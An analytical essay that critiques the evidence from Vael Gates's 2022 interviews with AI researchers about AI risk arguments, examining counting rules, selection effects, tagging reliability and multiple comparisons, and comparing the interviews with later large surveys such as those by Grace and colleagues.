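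Whether the safety community is insular depends on what its members know, which Gates didn't study. A direct test would be to ask them to predict the interviewees' answers. The nearest evidence is in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. Being too insular was one of the most common themes in their answers about the movement's mistakes. The reader may well have been right that the community is insular, but eleven transcripts, five of them from people picked for their opinions on safety, were weak evidence for it.

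Other readers had more modest uses for the transcripts. One was planning projects for AI researchers outside the alignment community and used the transcripts to work out how to address them. Another thought the CEO example should be used more widely with technical audiences. Both uses are reasonable because they only require that some researchers talk this way.

Two EA Forum posts from July 2022 cite the interviews while discussing scepticism about AI risk, but neither takes an argument or a figure from them. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller 2022) lists the series among resources for outreach. The other post mentions the transcripts as an effort to seek out people who disagree. Trötzmüller, who later wrote the project's walkthrough, had interviewed effective altruists and planned to report how many agreed with each of his two main questions. He dropped this plan because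 people discussing the second question kept returning to the first.

*Big Picture AI Safety* lists Gates's project among similar work but takes a more qualitative approach. Its rule for interpreting counts also applies to Gates's interviews. If N people expressed a view, at least N hold it and thought it worth raising, but the others may never have discussed it. In Gates's series, 17 interviewees called misuse a bigger problem than misalignment, but only 29 have any tag for this part of the discussion, so the other 80 did not necessarily disagree.

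### Two ways to count the same answers

The share of researchers who found the alignment argument valid is probably the most quotable figure in the statistical report, but it depends heavily on how responses are counted. Interviewees often said several things about the argument over an hour, and the tags record all of them. The report's main breakdown puts anyone who ever called the argument valid in the "valid" group, whatever else they said.

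Of the 95 people who answered the alignment question, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point. Those numbers add up to 113, so at least 18 people must have said both, and at most 37 called the argument valid without ever calling it invalid. Agreement is 58% under the report's rule, but at most 39% if people who also called the argument invalid are not counted as agreeing.

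The same arithmetic works for the shutdown question. For the arrival of AGI, the published tags give the overlap exactly.

| | Answered | Ever agreed | Ever disagreed | Did both | Share who ever agreed | Share who agreed and never disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive | 96 | 73 | 30 | 9 | 76% | 67% |
| The alignment argument is valid | 95 | 55 | 58 | at least 18 | 58% | at most 39% |
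| The shutdown argument is valid | 91 | 55 | 51 | at least 15 | 60% | at most 44% |

The choice of rule changes the result for the alignment question by 19 percentage points. The standard error on 58% of 95 people is about 5 points, so the choice of rule matters more than sampling error.

Both rules misclassify some people. The generous one counts a person who says "sure, in principle" and then explains at length why it won't matter, while the strict one excludes a person who objects at first but is persuaded by Gates's answer. A better rule would use each person's position at the end of the interview, and anyone could apply it by reading the 83 public transcripts.

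Answers to Gates's alignment question are also hard to tag because the question joins two claims, that systems will miss their designers' intentions and that this is dangerous. Someone who accepts the first claim but thinks small errors are harmless could reasonably receive either tag.

### Who answered, and who asked

Besides being self-selected, the people who answered Gates's emails were young, with a median age of about 30. Of the 97, 38 were PhD students, seven were master's students or undergraduates, and only three were full professors. Students write many conference papers, so the sample may fairly represent the people who submit to NeurIPS and ICML, but "AI researchers" may suggest a more senior group to a reader.

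Gates didn't ask every interviewee every question. Gates tended not to ask about working on alignment when an interviewee had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen, because such people could become frustrated. Of the 55 people who gave some answer, 13 (24%) were potentially interested in working on alignment. Those 13 were 13% of all interviewees, and the people Gates didn't ask were probably less interested than those Gates did ask.

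Skipped questions can also create a false pattern. Among people who answered both questions, 32% of those who ever called the alignment argument valid were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who never did. When people who didn't answer both questions are included, the figures are 21% and 10%, which makes it look as though accepting the argument doubles a person's interest.

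Gates chose a similar moment to ask people whether they had changed their minds. Gates tended not to ask those who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, and only made the question a regular one in later interviews. Of the 58 people who answered, 24 (41%) said yes. If everyone else would have said no, the share among all interviewees would be 25%.

The report itself calls the tagging "somewhat haphazard". Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang did most of it, and Gates helped and made occasional corrections but didn't check all the tags. Huang did not work blind, so knowing an interviewee's other answers could have influenced a borderline choice. With one main tagger, it is hard to know how often a second reader would have chosen differently. The team did record interviewees' research fields twice, once from the interviews and once from websites and Google Scholar, and the two versions didn't match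 closely. This hints that a second reader might have changed many of the tags, since a person's field ought to be easier to establish than whether they found an argument valid.

The interviewer's role in the conversation probably matters most. Of the 55 people who at any point called the alignment argument valid, 30 had not heard of AI alignment before. They were judging the argument minutes after first hearing it from a friendly person who believed it and was paying them for their time. Their agreement is decent evidence that the argument makes sense to AI researchers who are new to it, which is useful to anyone planning outreach. It is much weaker evidence of what they would have told a stranger a week earlier or later.

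Some answers about AGI also changed during the interviews. Gates notes in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that nine of the 30 people who said AGI wouldn't happen also estimated when it might. Gates's team checked four of these cases, and in all four the person said "won't happen" first. Gates may have persuaded them by describing recent progress, or they may have said "never" loosely and then corrected themselves. The counts don't show which explanation is right, though reading the individual transcripts could help.

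### Are the best researchers more worried?

Gates begins the takeaways with a "neat finding" that top researchers had more sympathy for the risk arguments. Among 67 people, those at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both the alignment and the shutdown arguments. The correlation was −0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1 (negative because the best university has rank 1), with a p-value of 0.002. If university rank were unrelated to the answers, a correlation this strong would occur by chance in about two of every thousand samples.

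Judging by the row numbers in the report's tables, the version of the analysis that Gates relied on compares 30 facts about the interviewees with 12 of their answers, which makes 360 pairs. If none of the pairs were related, about 18 would still pass the usual test of p < 0.05 by chance. The report lists 26 that pass. Some of them are probably real correlations, but most could be noise.

A common but rather strict correction for running many tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00014 here. The university finding misses that threshold by a wide margin. The finding that meets it is that researchers who work on inference were more likely to have heard of alignment, which is believable but not very interesting. The university result also appears for each argument separately and for belief in AGI, but these measures overlap and come from the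 same people, so they add less support than they seem to.

The report warns that it wouldn't be fair to call these correlations significant, and Gates calls the comparisons between subfields "chaotic" and says not to trust them. Gates spent more than 40 hours on the interactions between variables before giving up on publishing the full reasoning. Gates still planned to use this weak evidence to approach more researchers in inference and reinforcement learning and fewer in computer vision. That was sensible, because a mistake would only mean sending a few emails to the wrong people.

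### Did the interviews change anyone?

In the July 2022 email requesting permission to publish, Gates also asked participants whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it led them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) reported new actions, which are high numbers for a single conversation with a stranger.

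The follow-up answers are also people's own accounts of what changed their views. AI companies announced several striking systems between the interviews and the follow-up, so a researcher who had become more concerned by July might credit the interview, the news or both. To separate these effects, Gates could have randomly split the researchers who accepted the invitation, interviewed half in February and the other half after July, and asked everyone the same questions about AI risk in July. Any difference between the halves would then be due to the interviews. But Gates had designed the study to learn what researchers thought, so all of them heard the arguments and there was no control group.

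Answers to the question about beliefs also don't show which way the beliefs moved. An interviewee who came away convinced that the risk arguments were weak could truthfully answer yes. Some may have done so, since people who had never called the alignment argument valid reported lasting effects more often than people who had (about 21 of 35 against 21 of 47, calculated from the published percentages). The report's explanation is that unconvinced people still found the discussion intellectually interesting. They may also have had more room to change, or have become more firmly opposed.

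Whether people took a new action is a stricter test, but just as vague. Gates admits that it is hard to know what "a new action" was. But in optional comments, people who answered no mentioned things like projects and decisions, which suggests that they weren't thinking of trivial changes.

None of the 12 people who reported new actions had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Gates found this strange. If the pattern is real, stated interest would be a poor way to decide whom to follow up, but it may be chance. Eleven of the 13 interested people answered the follow-up, and if each had a 15% chance of taking a new action, the same as everyone else, there was about a one in six chance that none of them would report one.

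Saying "I changed my mind" in the interview better predicted what people reported later. It correlated at 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect, and Gates recommends asking people whether they changed their minds as a litmus test. The correlation shows that people were consistent over five months. But both answers are the same person's opinion of the same conversation, so it can't show that the change was large or affected anything they did.

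### What surveys do better, and worse

A much larger survey drew on the same two conferences a few months after the interviews. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 738 researchers answered it between June and August 2022. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2060. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2164.

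Gates described AGI to interviewees in terms of jobs. Among those who expected it, the most common answer was between 50 and 200 years, which 29 people gave at some point, while 23 gave a date within 50 years. These answers look unusually conservative compared with the survey's 2060 forecast for tasks, but not compared with its 2164 forecast for occupations. Since the change from tasks to occupations moves the survey's forecast by 104 years, the gap between the interviews and the 2060 forecast isn't good evidence of a difference of opinion.

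A survey can measure how wording affects answers by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. In their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some people how likely human-level AI was by certain years, and asked others in what year it would reach certain probabilities. The 50% point was 34 years away with the first wording and 17 years away with the second. Gates had one script and kept adjusting it, so nobody can work out how much its wording affected the answers.

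A larger sample doesn't solve every problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI by which to judge them.

The surveys mostly don't give respondents' reasons. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Anyone who wants to change those numbers, or judge whether to take them seriously, learns little from them about what the respondents had in mind. Gates's interviewees explained their views. Among those who didn't want to work on alignment, some had other research priorities, some wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems, and some felt they weren't close enough to the forefront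 to be useful. Each of these reasons needs a different reply. Readers can also go back to a transcript and disagree with its tag, but they can't examine the reasoning behind a survey response of "10%".

One careful transcript is enough to establish that a working researcher holds a particular objection and to show how they defend it under questioning. Estimating how common the objection is requires a representative sample.

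### Why the 2022 answers are history

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. Gates interviewed researchers near the end of the first period, so their estimates of when AGI would arrive, and their objections based on what AI couldn't yet do, predate the larger shift.

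Later surveys suggest that researchers' opinions have kept changing. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 round, summarizes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Familiarity with alignment is harder to compare. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 47% of the AI experts surveyed knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well". Gates's 41% included people who had merely heard of alignment, which is a lower standard. But the 2025 sample included AI safety researchers, who would be expected to know the term. Familiarity has probably grown, but the two figures can't show by how much.

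The subjects researchers discuss have changed as well. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2022 only 28 of Gates's interviewees said anything that Huang tagged as a view on policy. The most common view, held by eleven of them, was that policymakers don't know enough about AI. Five wanted regulation that wouldn't slow research down, and none of the twelve policy tags mentions a pause.
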